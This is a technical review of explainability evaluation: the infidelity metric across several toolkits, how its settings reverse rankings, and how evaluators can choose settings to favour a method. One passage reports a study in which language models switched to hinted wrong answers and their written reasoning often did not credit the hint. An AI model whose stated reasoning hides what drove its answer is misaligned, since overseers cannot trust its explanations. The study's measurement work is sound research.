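The table compares the infidelity metric in Captum, Quantus, InterpretDL, BEExAI and attribench (a library for comparing attribution methods), based on their code or documentation. The InterpretDL row describes its image version.

| Program | Perturbation | Fill value | Perturbations per input | Model output | Form of I | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Supplied by the user | User's choice | 10 by default | User's choice | Difference or mask | Off by default |
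| Quantus | Patches of size 4 | Black | 10 by default | Logit | Difference | No option |
| InterpretDL | Sliding squares of 32, 64 and 128 pixels | 127 (medium gray) | 1,235 for a 224 × 224 image | Logit | Mask | Always |
| BEExAI | Whole input replaced | Noise close to zero | 5 | Prediction for the chosen label | Difference | No option |
| attribench | Supplied by the user | User's choice | User's choice | One or more, chosen by the user | Difference | Always |

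Only Captum lets the user follow the rule for both kinds of attribution. The other four programs use one form of I for both. InterpretDL uses masks, which put rate attributions at a disadvantage, and the remaining three use differences, which put contribution attributions at a disadvantage. Users of those three can avoid the problem by converting contributions to rates first.

Captum has no built-in perturbation, so its infidelity score depends on the one the user supplies. The example in its documentation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to an image and uses a model that returns probabilities. Kokhlikyan and colleagues demonstrate the metric on six short film reviews, also with small noise, and all six explanations score 0.00. These scores are hard to interpret because small noise barely changes the output, so even a poor attribution scores close to zero. In the two-feature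 example, an attribution of all zeros would score 0.009 under noise with a standard deviation of 0.03.

A 4 × 4 patch in Quantus covers 0.03% of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Yeh and colleagues used squares of 10 × 10 to 30 × 30 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Quantus cites their code for its choice of square patches, which limit the metric to images. Its `normalise` setting can't replace β because it divides the attribution by its own maximum, without using the observed changes.

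Researchers who want β in Quantus have to add it themselves. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) does so and describes the rescaling as consistent with the original paper. It also fills the patches with random values instead of black. Because of these two changes, its scores are not comparable with default Quantus scores.

*InterpretDL.* InterpretDL's smallest square is larger than the largest that Yeh and colleagues used on ImageNet, and a 128-pixel square covers about a third of a 224 × 224 image. The squares move 8 pixels at a time, which takes 1,235 altered copies of the image for the three sizes. According to a comment in the code, the original program moves them 1 pixel at a time, which would take about 72,600 copies for the same sizes. The positions are fixed, so repeated runs on the same explanation have no sampling error.

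The mask compares each pixel with its replacement, so a pixel that goes from 126 to 127 gets a 1, just like one that goes from 0 to 127. A pixel that was already 127 gets a 0.

InterpretDL also stores the observed changes, Δ, after it scores an image's first explanation and reuses them for the next explanation. This saves time, since Δ doesn't depend on the attribution. But the program also reuses them for new images unless the user sets `recompute=True`. Someone who loops over a folder of images with the default setting would test every later image's explanation against the first image's changes.

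A separate version for text replaces tokens (words or pieces of words) with a padding symbol. For short texts, it slides a window of one to five tokens along the text. For long texts, it makes 200 copies and replaces a random 1–5% of the tokens in each. It uses a mask and β like the image version, but lacks that version's switch to logits.

*BEExAI.* According to its documentation, BEExAI adds noise to the input. The code does something else:

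1. It draws noise ε with a standard deviation of 0.003, the same value as in Captum's example.
2. It sets I to x − ε.
3. It gives the model x − I, which equals ε.

The model therefore receives near-zero noise in place of the original input. This is still a legitimate version of infidelity, since Yeh and colleagues include a noisy baseline in their list. But the noise is so small that all five perturbations are nearly the same, so the score tests only whether the total x·φ matches f(x) − f(0). In the two-feature example, the attribution (7, 0) gets a perfect score because 7 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 7, although it gives x₂ no importance.

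For regression models, BEExAI also takes the absolute value of the observed change but keeps the sign of the change predicted by the attributions. This penalizes correct attributions whenever the model's output is lower than its output for an input of zeros. For the model −3x₁ − x₂, the gradient correctly predicts a change of −7, but the program records 7, so the score is (−7 − 7)² = 196. The gradient with its signs reversed would score 0.

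*attribench.* Users can supply several kinds of perturbation and model output, and the program reports a separate score for each combination, so it is easy to see whether a ranking depends on these choices. attribench also draws each perturbation once and applies it to every attribution method, which reduces the influence of chance on the differences between methods.

The table applies the five programs' choices to the two-feature model to show how far apart their scores can be. Quantus and InterpretDL accept only images for these tests, so their scores are calculated with each program's form of I and treatment of β, but by setting one feature at a time to zero. The attribench score uses the same perturbation.

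| Choices | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, with the noise from its documentation | 0 | 0.00008 |
| Quantus | 0 | 72 |
| InterpretDL | 4.05 | 0 |
| BEExAI | 0 | 144 |
| attribench | 0 | 2.45 |

Gradient × input scores anywhere from 0 to 144, and it beats the gradient only with InterpretDL's choices.

### Which differences can change the ranking

Some of these differences don't change which of two attributions scores better. By Shanklin and colleagues' test, two versions of a metric rank explanations of the same prediction identically if one version's score equals the other's times a positive constant, plus another constant. The constants can depend on the input and the model but not on the explanation.

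Changing the units rescales the infidelity scores but keeps their order. If a house-price model and its attributions switch from dollars to thousands of dollars, every score falls by a factor of a million. For a linear model with I as the difference, changing the amount of noise also keeps the order, because noise ten times as large multiplies every score by 100.

Rescaling the scores can change which method has the better average, even if it doesn't change which method does better on any single input. Suppose method A scores 1 and 10 on two inputs, and method B scores 2 and 8. B has the lower, and so better, average, 5 against 5.5. If a different version of the metric divides all scores on the second input by 10, A's average becomes 1 and B's becomes 1.4. A now has the better average, although A still does better on the first input and B on the second. BEExAI returns only the average over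 inputs, so its users can't check for this.

β fails the test because it takes a different value for each attribution. With I as the difference, ten times the gradient loses to gradient × input without β (1,012.5 against 72) and wins with it (0 against 2.45). The form of I can also reverse the ranking, as the two-feature example showed, and so can each of the following choices.

A contribution is relative to a baseline, so a mask works only if the test's fill value matches that baseline. If the test replaces each feature with 2 instead of 0, the observed changes are −3 and 2, because raising x₁ from 1 to 2 increases the output. With masks, the gradient now scores 18.5 and gradient × input scores 20, so gradient × input no longer has the better score. With β, the scores are 4.05 and 6.48, a wider gap, partly because the gradient's β is negative. InterpretDL fills squares with gray, so Integrated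 Gradients with a black baseline has the same mismatch there. The gradient paired with differences would score 0 for any fill value, but only because this model is linear.

In a nonlinear model, the size of the perturbation can change which explanation scores better. Take the earlier function 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Under small noise, the gradient (0.034) predicts the change in output almost exactly and scores better than Integrated Gradients. If the test sets x to zero, the output falls by 0.993, so Integrated Gradients has an infidelity of 0 and the gradient has 0.92. The form of I doesn't cause this reversal, because a difference and a mask are the same at x = 1 when the test removes the feature. Tests that use patches of 4 pixels and squares of 128 could rank explanations of an image model differently for the same reason.

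*Logit or probability.* If the two-feature model's output is a logit, the probability is 99.9%. It falls by 1.7 percentage points without x₁ and by 4.7 points without x₂. With differences and β, the gradient scores 0.00010 on the probability and gradient × input scores 0.00003. The gradient was perfect for the logit but scores worse than gradient × input for the probability, because removing x₂ changes the probability 2.7 times as much as removing x₁ does, compared with 1.3 times for the logit.

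Mixing logits and probabilities is even riskier without β. Iselborn and colleagues computed explanations from logits and evaluated them on probabilities, which they describe as common practice. In the example, the gradient of the logit predicts changes of 3 and 4, but the probability changes by less than 0.05. The gradient's unscaled infidelity is about 12.3, roughly 10,000 times that of an all-zero attribution.

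Using too few perturbations can change the ranking by chance. If a program picks at random which feature to set to zero, each draw gives gradient × input a squared error of either 0 or 144. The average over ten draws has a standard error of about 23, compared with about 3 for 640 draws.

The same problem occurs with real image models. Iselborn and colleagues repeatedly drew between 20 and 640 perturbations for explanations of a model that classifies skin lesions. Unless they drew many perturbations, the scores of different methods overlapped so much that the methods were hard to tell apart. Their procedure understates the uncertainty, because all the draws came from one pool of 640. For their own comparisons they used 640 perturbations per image and 1,280 per row of tabular data, and Yeh and colleagues used 1,000. The defaults are far lower, at 10 in Captum and Quantus and 5 in BEExAI.

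But using many perturbations is slow. With 640, one evaluation of the skin-lesion model typically took about 95 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. Iselborn and colleagues propose a different metric that avoids random draws and runs almost ten times as fast.

A raw infidelity score means little by itself because so many choices affect its size. The library CrucibleXAI still grades scores on a fixed scale, from "excellent" for scores up to 0.02 to "very poor" for scores above 0.20. When the test sets each feature of the two-feature model to zero, an attribution of all zeros scores 0.0012 ("excellent") if the model returns a probability and 12.5 ("very poor") if it returns a logit.

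## The test that ran one metric in four implementations

In their 2023 survey, Le and colleagues compared implementations of the infidelity metric on a real image model. They picked infidelity because four toolkits offered it, more than offered any other metric.

The test used one handwritten digit from MNIST and a classifier from the original infidelity paper. It explained the classifier's prediction with Integrated Gradients, Saliency (the plain gradient) and GradientShap, which estimates SHAP values from gradients at random points between the input and randomly chosen baselines. Quantus produced all three explanations, so differences between programs that generate explanations could not affect the comparison.

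They then computed infidelity, where lower scores are better, with the original code and with Quantus, Captum and InterpretDL, all at default settings. They left out the fourth toolkit, XAI-Bench, because it did not specify its input format and would have needed major changes.

| Program | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency | Saliency ÷ Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
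| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

The same Integrated Gradients explanation scores about 20,000 times higher in Quantus than in the original code. Lower scores are better, so anyone who compares scores from different papers without checking the software could wrongly conclude that Saliency in Captum (7,423) beats Integrated Gradients in Quantus (24,780). Both programs rank Integrated Gradients first.

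### The same order with different distances

All four programs rank Integrated Gradients first, GradientShap second and Saliency last. If the three toolkits had ordered the methods at random, the chance of all three matching the original code's order would have been 1 in 216.

But some of the gaps are small. GradientShap scores only 3% higher than Integrated Gradients in Quantus, and Saliency scores only 5% higher than GradientShap in Captum. Le and colleagues report one score for each combination and no repeat runs, so it is unclear whether these methods would rank in the same order if the test were repeated.

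The programs also differ in how much better they rate one method than another. In Captum, the gap between Integrated Gradients and GradientShap (1,363) is larger than the gap between GradientShap and Saliency (325). In InterpretDL, the first gap is 0.83 and the second is 10.62. A Captum user would conclude that GradientShap is nearly as bad as Saliency, while an InterpretDL user would conclude that it is nearly as good as Integrated Gradients.

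Le and colleagues describe the correlation among the toolkits as relatively strong. The correlation with the original code's scores is above 0.999 for Quantus and InterpretDL, but only about 0.68 for Captum. With only three data points, none of these figures means much. Two unrelated sets of three random numbers have a correlation at least as strong as 0.68, positive or negative, about half the time. The near-perfect correlations arise mostly because, outside Captum, Saliency scores far above the other two methods, which score close together.

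### Why some scores are in the thousands

Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the programs' different default perturbations. The definition by Yeh and colleagues allows these differences. The scaling factor β is also a likely cause. The original code and InterpretDL apply β, and their scores range from about 1 to 14. Scores from Quantus, which has no such option, and Captum, which leaves it off by default, are in the thousands or millions.

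The size of the scores supports this inference. Infidelity is a mean of squares, so its square root gives the typical gap between predicted and observed changes. For Integrated Gradients, this gap is 1.1 with the original code, 1.5 in InterpretDL, 76 in Captum and 157 in Quantus. For Saliency in Quantus, it is about 2,300. The logits of a digit classifier usually differ by tens at most, so covering part of a digit is unlikely to change a logit by 157. Most of the gap must therefore come from predicted changes that are far too large.

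β corrects exactly this kind of error and caps the score at the mean squared change in the model's output. If no perturbation changed the logit by more than 30, for instance, no scaled score could exceed 900, whatever the perturbation. A different perturbation alone would therefore struggle to produce Quantus's scores in a program that applies β.

Leaving out β doesn't explain why the predictions were so large in the first place. One possible reason is the pixel scale, since the same attribution would predict changes 255 times as large with pixel values from 0 to 255 as with values from 0 to 1.

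Saliency's explanations may also have lost their signs. An example in Quantus's documentation computes Saliency with `abs=True`, which takes the absolute value of each gradient. If two pixels have gradients of 5 and −5, dimming both by the same amount should leave the output roughly unchanged, but without signs, the predicted changes add up instead of canceling. If Le and colleagues used this setting, it would have put Saliency at a disadvantage in all four programs, which might partly explain why it ranks last in each.

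The inference about β also depends on software versions. The survey lists Quantus 0.3.1, Captum 0.5.0 and InterpretDL 2.4.1, but the Captum and Quantus defaults described here come from newer releases. The evidence that the original code applies β is stronger, because the documentation for both Captum and InterpretDL mentions it. Running Captum on the same perturbations with and without β would test the inference directly. If β reduced the scores from thousands to single digits, scaling would account for most of the gap.

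### What "default settings" leaves out

Captum's row in the table depends on a perturbation that Le and colleagues do not describe. Captum has no default, so they must have supplied one. They probably didn't use the noise from Captum's documentation, which has a standard deviation of 0.003. For noise that small to produce a typical gap of 76, the attribution and the model's gradient would have to differ by about 25,000 (the square root of the summed squared differences).

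InterpretDL also requires enlarging the MNIST digits, because its smallest square is 32 pixels wide and a digit is only 28. By default, it resizes images to 224 pixels wide, eight times the original width, so its three squares cover 4 × 4, 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 of the original pixels.

The smallest of these squares covers the same area as the default patch in Quantus. The two programs' scores for Integrated Gradients still differ by a factor of about 10,500, so patch size is unlikely to be the main cause. The programs also use different fill colors.

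### Comparing within a toolkit

Le and colleagues conclude that researchers should not directly compare values from different toolkits, but that comparisons within one toolkit are still valuable. The experiment strongly supports the first claim. One clear counterexample would show that scores with the same name may not be comparable, and the table has several.

The second half has much weaker support. The experiment used one image, one model and one setting per program. Two of its three methods are also closely related, because GradientShap estimates the same quantity as Integrated Gradients when the baseline is black and no noise is added. The shared ranking therefore shows little more than that four programs rated these two methods better than Saliency on one digit.

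The digit also makes some disagreements less likely, because MNIST pixels are mostly pure black or white. If they are stored as 0 and 1 and the test replaces them with black, a difference and a mask are almost identical. Choosing one over the other reversed the ranking in the two-feature example but could hardly do so here. Photographs have many intermediate values, so the same programs might rank the methods differently on them.

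The experiment also doesn't show that the shared ranking is right. Le and colleagues note that, as in the original paper, the noisy-looking Saliency map gets the worst scores and the more concise maps get better ones. But a noisy map can be faithful to a model that relies on scattered pixels. Four implementations of the same formula could also share a bias.

### A follow-up on time series

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025, reports that papers use the same metric name for different definitions. Far more researchers have documented this confusion over names than have run competing programs on the same explanations.

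*Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) covers toolkits that support time series, such as heart recordings. The three evaluation toolkits it identifies contain 52 metrics. Only ROC-AUC had two independent implementations, one in Quantus and one in time_interpret, and they gave consistent scores. Christin Seifert worked on both this study and the 2023 survey.

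We can infer little about infidelity from this agreement. Computing ROC-AUC requires knowing which features are relevant. It is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Suppose three features have attributions of 4, 3 and −1.5, and only the first and third are relevant. The score is 0.5, because the first has a higher attribution than the second but the third doesn't. The calculation uses no perturbation, replacement value or model output, so programmers have few choices to make.

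The attribution methods varied more across toolkits than the metric did. Peter and colleagues compared five methods, using a network that detects right bundle branch block, a heart condition. Four methods gave identical explanations when the settings matched, but Integrated Gradients gave different ones even though both programs used a baseline of zero and 50 steps. One program relied on the explanation library Captum and the other on a different library, Zennit.

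Over 443 test recordings, the average rank correlation between the two sets of attributions was −0.14, and no recording had a correlation above 0.5. The top 5% of points had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.26, so about 40% of the points in one list were also in the other, compared with 5% expected by chance. The two rankings therefore partly matched on the most important points and differed on the rest. In Peter and colleagues' example, only the Zennit version highlights the M-shaped pattern that doctors associate with the condition.

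Small numerical errors could hardly cause a disagreement this large. The programs may process the attributions differently, but Peter and colleagues do not identify the cause. Two researchers who report the infidelity of "Integrated Gradients" could therefore get different scores even if they use the same metric code. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by generating every explanation in Quantus.

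The direct evidence on separate toolkits is limited. These two studies cover only infidelity, where scores differed enormously, and ROC-AUC, where they agreed. Peter and colleagues caution that their results do not show how common such differences are.

### Two ways to remove an edge

Graph neural networks provide more controlled evidence. They make predictions about graphs, such as molecules, and each node repeatedly updates its state using messages from its neighbors. An explanation can rank the edges by importance, and a deletion test then removes the highest-ranked ones.

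*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) compares two ways to program edge removal. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recalculates everything that depends on it. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero.

Suppose a node averages messages of 6, 3 and 3 from three neighbors, which gives 4. The test removes the two edges that carry the 3s. Under structural deletion, only one neighbor remains and the average rises to 6. Under message suppression, the two messages become zero but the node still divides by three, so the average falls to 2. The same two edges therefore appear to lower the value under structural deletion and raise it under message suppression.

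Di Mauro and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to build two edge rankings for each graph, one for each kind of removal. They then scored each ranking with both versions of the deletion test. They trained 40 models for each combination of dataset and network type, with ten random seeds at each of four depths, and tested up to 50 graphs per model.

One network type, GIN, served as a control because it adds messages without averaging or reweighting them, so a missing message has the same effect as a message of zero. The two tests should agree on GIN, and they did, to within about 0.00001 on the logit. The other two types, GCN and GATv2, weight each message according to the node's other connections.

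Eleven combinations of dataset and network type remained for the main comparison. In nine of them, the ranking built with the same kind of removal as the test had the higher deletion score. In a tenth, on a synthetic dataset, the ranking based on message suppression scored higher in both tests, by 1.24 under message suppression and 0.11 under structural deletion. The eleventh gave no clear result.

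The way edges were counted also affected the outcome. The graphs store each undirected edge as two directed ones, and the main test ranks and removes these separately. When Di Mauro and colleagues treated each pair as one edge, the winner depended on the kind of removal in all eleven combinations.

They repeated the comparison with GNNExplainer, a method that learns which edges preserve a prediction. The two tests gave the same GNNExplainer ranking measurably different logit scores in seven of the eleven combinations. In only four combinations, the rankings based on the two kinds of removal each scored better than the other on the test that used their own kind. This result is more tentative, because GNNExplainer often gave quite different rankings when rerun on the same graph.

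Di Mauro and colleagues isolate one programming choice and show that it can reverse a ranking, which a comparison of whole toolkits at default settings can't do. They wrote both versions of the test themselves, so their study doesn't measure how often released toolkits differ. They consider neither version correct in general. Structural deletion suits questions about what would happen without a connection, although it can create chemically impossible molecules, while message suppression suits questions about how the model uses information passed along the connection.

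### Three classifiers for language models

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers test whether this text is faithful. These tests can have a similar problem to tests of feature attributions. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) added hints toward wrong answers to 498 questions and gave the questions to 12 open-weight models. The study kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and counted the reasoning as faithful if it acknowledged the hint as a factor.

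Young applied three classifiers to these cases. The first searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second starts with the same search and sends the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The third uses Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, not just mentioned in passing.

| Model | Text patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
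|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the second classifier and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The design explains part of the variation. The second classifier keeps every case the text patterns find, so its rate can never be lower than theirs.

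The classifiers disagree most on sycophancy hints, which exert social pressure on the model. The second classifier accepts 97.3% of these cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepts only 53.9%. Of 2,034 cases, 883 pass only with the second classifier and 2 pass only with Claude Sonnet 4. The reasoning nearly always mentions the hint, but the classifiers differ on whether a mention is enough. Young therefore treats the classifiers as using different definitions of faithfulness, which makes this case more similar to the two metrics called Sufficiency than to the four implementations of infidelity.

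Two classifiers can also have similar averages but disagree on many individual cases. For hints about how the answer will be graded, the two classifiers' rates differ by 2.9 percentage points, but the classifiers disagree on 543 of 2,829 cases, or 19%. Most of these disagreements cancel out in the averages.

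## How settings within one toolkit change which method wins

A researcher who runs every comparison in one toolkit avoids the differences between toolkits, but still has to choose the settings. Changing a metric's settings can affect which attribution method scores best as much as switching toolkits can.

### Three influential settings

The Quantus guidelines highlight three settings: the perturbation, the treatment of signs and the normalization. The perturbation determines what input the model receives. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods with a deletion test on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking changed depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. This may be partly because the replacements carry information themselves. For most of the replacements tested, the model still confidently predicted a class when the image consisted entirely of replacement pixels.

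Settings for signs and normalization change the attributions before the metric uses them. Faithfulness Correlation, a Quantus metric, removes random sets of features and correlates their summed attributions with the drop in the output. Suppose the loan applicant had missed three payments instead of one, and the test sets one feature at a time to zero. Zeroing income lowers the logit by 3, zeroing history lowers it by 4, and zeroing missed payments raises it by 4.5. Gradient × input gives attributions of 3, 4 and −4.5, so the correlation is 1. If the program drops the signs, the attributions become 3, 4 and 4.5, and the correlation falls to −0.68.

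An attribution of 2, 3 and 1 wrongly counts the missed payments in the applicant's favor. It scores 0.91 with either setting, which is lower than the exact attribution's score when the program keeps signs and higher when the program drops them.

Normalization can change a method's score when the program also drops signs. For the original applicant, with one missed payment, gradient × input gives 3, 4 and −1.5. Subtracting the mean, a common first step in normalization, turns these into 1.17, 2.17 and −3.33 and keeps their order. But if the program then drops signs, missed payments move from last place to first, and the deletion score worsens from −4.00 to −0.67. Dropping signs without subtracting the mean left the score unchanged.

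### Fourteen metrics and four replacement values

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023), Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ran 14 Quantus metrics on nine attribution methods. They used two models with 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a third model with 2,000 smaller CIFAR10 images. They also scored three dummy explanations that ignore the model: random numbers, an edge detector and a blob in the center of the image.

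For one of the ImageNet models, they repeated the six faithfulness metrics with four replacement values: black, white, a random value between 0 and 1, and a "uniform" value drawn between the image's lowest and highest values. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Twelve explanations form 66 pairs, so each pair that changes order lowers τ by about 0.03.

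Only Selectivity, which removes square patches in order of importance, kept nearly the same ranking. Its τ stayed above 0.85 between any two replacements, so at most about five pairs changed order. For the other five metrics, every τ was below 0.9. For Pixel-Flipping and the Monotonicity metric by Arya and colleagues, some τ values were below 0.2, so at least 40% of the pairs changed order, compared with about 50% for two unrelated rankings.

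Pixel-Flipping removed 224 pixels per step and Selectivity removed 196, so the amount removed is unlikely to explain the contrast. The shape of the removed area might explain it, because a solid square hides part of an object whatever color fills it, while scattered pixels add a pattern that depends on the fill color.

Selectivity's stability doesn't make it a good test of faithfulness. With ResNet-50, both Selectivity and Pixel-Flipping ranked the random numbers well. Monotonicity ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on another. No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummies poorly for every model and dataset. Ranking the random numbers well is the clearest failure, because a central blob often covers the subject of a photograph and edges can matter to a classifier. The Quantus guidelines recommend scoring a random explanation to check a metric, and Selectivity would have failed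 that check here.

Stassin and colleagues also had to make Monotonicity return a percentage because the original version consistently returned False. In the Quantus tutorial described earlier, the same metric returned True for all twenty explanations, even though it was also run with black pixels and 224 steps. The cause of the difference is unclear.

### The demonstration in the Quantus paper

Hedström and colleagues included a chart in the Quantus paper to show that a single setting, such as the value used to replace pixels, can change the ranking of methods. The accompanying notebook scores four methods with Faithfulness Correlation. One of them, FusionGrad, averages gradients over noisy copies of both the input and the model. The notebook uses 12 combinations of settings: two replacement values (the mean or a uniform value), three sizes for the set of replaced pixels (2, 52 or 102) and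 two kinds of correlation. The table counts how often each method took each place.

| Method | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| FusionGrad | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| GradientShap | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Saliency came first in five combinations and last in four, so a researcher who tried only one could have reported either result. But the notebook uses only 17 photographs and 10 random sets of pixels for each. Even if attributions and output changes were unrelated, the average correlation would have a standard error of about 0.08. When pixels were replaced with the mean in sets of two and scored with the standard (Pearson) correlation, Saliency got 0.12 and GradientShap −0.06, a gap of only about one and a half standard errors of the difference. By chance, each method would also come first in three of the 12 combinations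 on average. So we can't tell from the notebook whether the settings or luck changed the ranking. Stassin and colleagues used 2,000 images, so their study is much better evidence.

The notebook also contains a choice about the signs of the scores. In a separate comparison of the four methods, Integrated Gradients has the lowest stored faithfulness score, −0.08. It ranks first because the code takes the absolute value of every score before ranking the methods.

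### Choosing settings to favor one method

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), two of whom also worked on Quantus, asked in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* what an evaluator could achieve by deliberately choosing settings. They limited the evaluator to settings common in published work, so that a reader would have no reason to object.

They focused on faithfulness metrics, which have at least three settings to choose, while metrics that compare an explanation with a marked region usually have one or none. They used a deletion test and the area under its curve, so lower scores are better. The evaluator could vary three things:

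- the number of pixels removed per step: 14, 28 or 56 for small images, and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet
- the replacement: Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blur
- normalization: on or off

These make 18 combinations, but in practice only nine may be distinct, because ordinary normalization doesn't change the pixel order when the program keeps signs.

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared Saliency with KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. They used three sets of small images (MNIST digits, FashionMNIST clothing and PneumoniaMNIST chest X-rays) as well as ImageNet. On MNIST, changing only the replacement moved LRP from last place to first:

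| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

They tested two strategies. In the first, the evaluator picks the settings that give one method its best score. A developer could do this for a new method and then quote published scores for competing methods. The scores fell by 66–82%, but part of this drop is probably an artifact. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps. A score of 25.19 is far too high for an average probability, so the program appears to add up the probabilities from each step. Removing 56 pixels at a time would then roughly halve the score without any change in the explanation.

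The second strategy applies the same settings to all the methods and tries to make one of them look better than its rivals. For a metric where higher scores are better, the evaluator maximizes

score of the favored method − sum of the other methods' scores

The sign must be reversed for the deletion test. The next table shows which method scored best with the starting settings (28 or 224 pixels, uniform noise, no normalization) and with settings chosen to favor each method.

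| Images | Starting settings | Chosen for LRP | Chosen for Saliency | Chosen for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

On the chest X-rays, the evaluator could make any of the three methods win. Across all four datasets, the favored method wasn't already ahead in eight cases, and the manipulation put it first in three of them. Two of these wins were narrow, with KernelSHAP beating Saliency 19.55 to 19.95 on the X-rays and Saliency beating KernelSHAP 19.61 to 19.99. On ImageNet, where the test used only 100 photographs, Saliency always stayed ahead. But the settings chosen for KernelSHAP cut its deficit there from 3% to 0.6%, which would make Saliency's lead easy to dismiss.

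The search probably did not always find the most favorable settings for each method. On MNIST, the settings chosen for KernelSHAP give the other two methods a combined score 10.26 above KernelSHAP's. The starting settings, which were among the available options, give a gap of 21.48, which is better for KernelSHAP by the formula's standard. The formula is also a poor guide to which method ranks first, because small steps inflate every score and so enlarge the differences. An evaluator who cared only about first place could look at the ranking for each of the 18 combinations.

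### Averaging ranks over many settings

To guard against the effect of settings, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods separately for every combination of settings and averages each method's ranks. A lower average is better. The best method in a combination gets 0, the next gets 1 and so on, and the program divides these numbers by the number of methods. With three methods, the possible ranks are 0, 0.33 and 0.67.

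| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

LRP comes first overall, barely ahead of KernelSHAP, and Saliency comes last. This is nearly the reverse of the result with the starting settings, where Saliency won on three of the four datasets.

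Some of these average ranks are hard to reconcile with the manipulation tests. On ImageNet, Saliency won with the starting settings and with all three manipulated ones, yet it has the worst average rank. On FashionMNIST, KernelSHAP's average of 0.22 requires it to have come first in at least a third of the combinations, yet Saliency won even with the settings chosen to favor KernelSHAP. Either the search missed better settings or the ranks contain mistakes. At least one rank is wrong, because the three ranks for a dataset should add up to 1 and those for PneumoniaMNIST add up to 0.91.

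Averaging makes it harder to benefit from a single lucky setting, but someone still has to decide which settings to average. In the MNIST scores, averaging over one noise setting and one blur setting gives Saliency a mean place of 0.5 and LRP a mean place of 1, so Saliency wins. If the evaluator adds two more strengths of blur that produce the same order as the first, LRP's mean place falls to 0.5 and Saliency's rises to 0.75, so LRP wins. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set of options could make manipulation easier. The ranks also depend on which methods are included, so they are not comparable across tasks.

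The other drawback is computing time, since 18 combinations require 18 evaluations of every method. Stassin and colleagues needed about 22 hours to score one attribution method on one robustness metric, with five jobs running in parallel. Repeating that for all 18 combinations would take more than two weeks.

### Later work

*Bridging the Gap in XAI*, a 2025 paper on metrics and regulatory compliance, accepts the finding. It describes adjusting the evaluation's settings as one form of manipulation and optimizing the explanation for a particular metric as another.

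A metric tends to favor explanation methods that use the same perturbation it does, as in Yeh and colleagues' infidelity experiments. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) makes this argument for a wide range of metrics and points out that a researcher can define a new explanation method as whatever attribution scores best on a metric.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* applies this idea by training a network to produce attributions with the best possible insertion and deletion curves. Its attributions also scored well on other kinds of metrics, so training on a metric doesn't have to produce bad explanations. But a high score on the metric used for training is weak evidence of quality, because the method was built to achieve it.

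Picard and colleagues looked for a better replacement, which they argue should remove information without producing images unlike the training data. They found that, among the usual replacements, those that do better on one goal do worse on the other. Filling the gaps with a generative model doesn't solve this. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model may fill the gap with snow again, so the information the classifier relies on is still in the image.

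One alternative to the standard replacements is an image optimized so that the model's final layer receives only zeros. It removed information more efficiently than the standard replacements and stayed closer to the training data. However, it has to be computed separately for each model. A better replacement also doesn't by itself show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

Picard and colleagues also tested two apparent solutions. Insertion rankings were more stable than deletion rankings, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, but the resulting rankings still changed with the replacement. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) offers a related measure, available in Quantus for many metrics, that compares an explanation's score with its inverse's score.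 For a deletion test, this comparison is similar to the difference that Picard and colleagues tested, so it may have the same weakness.

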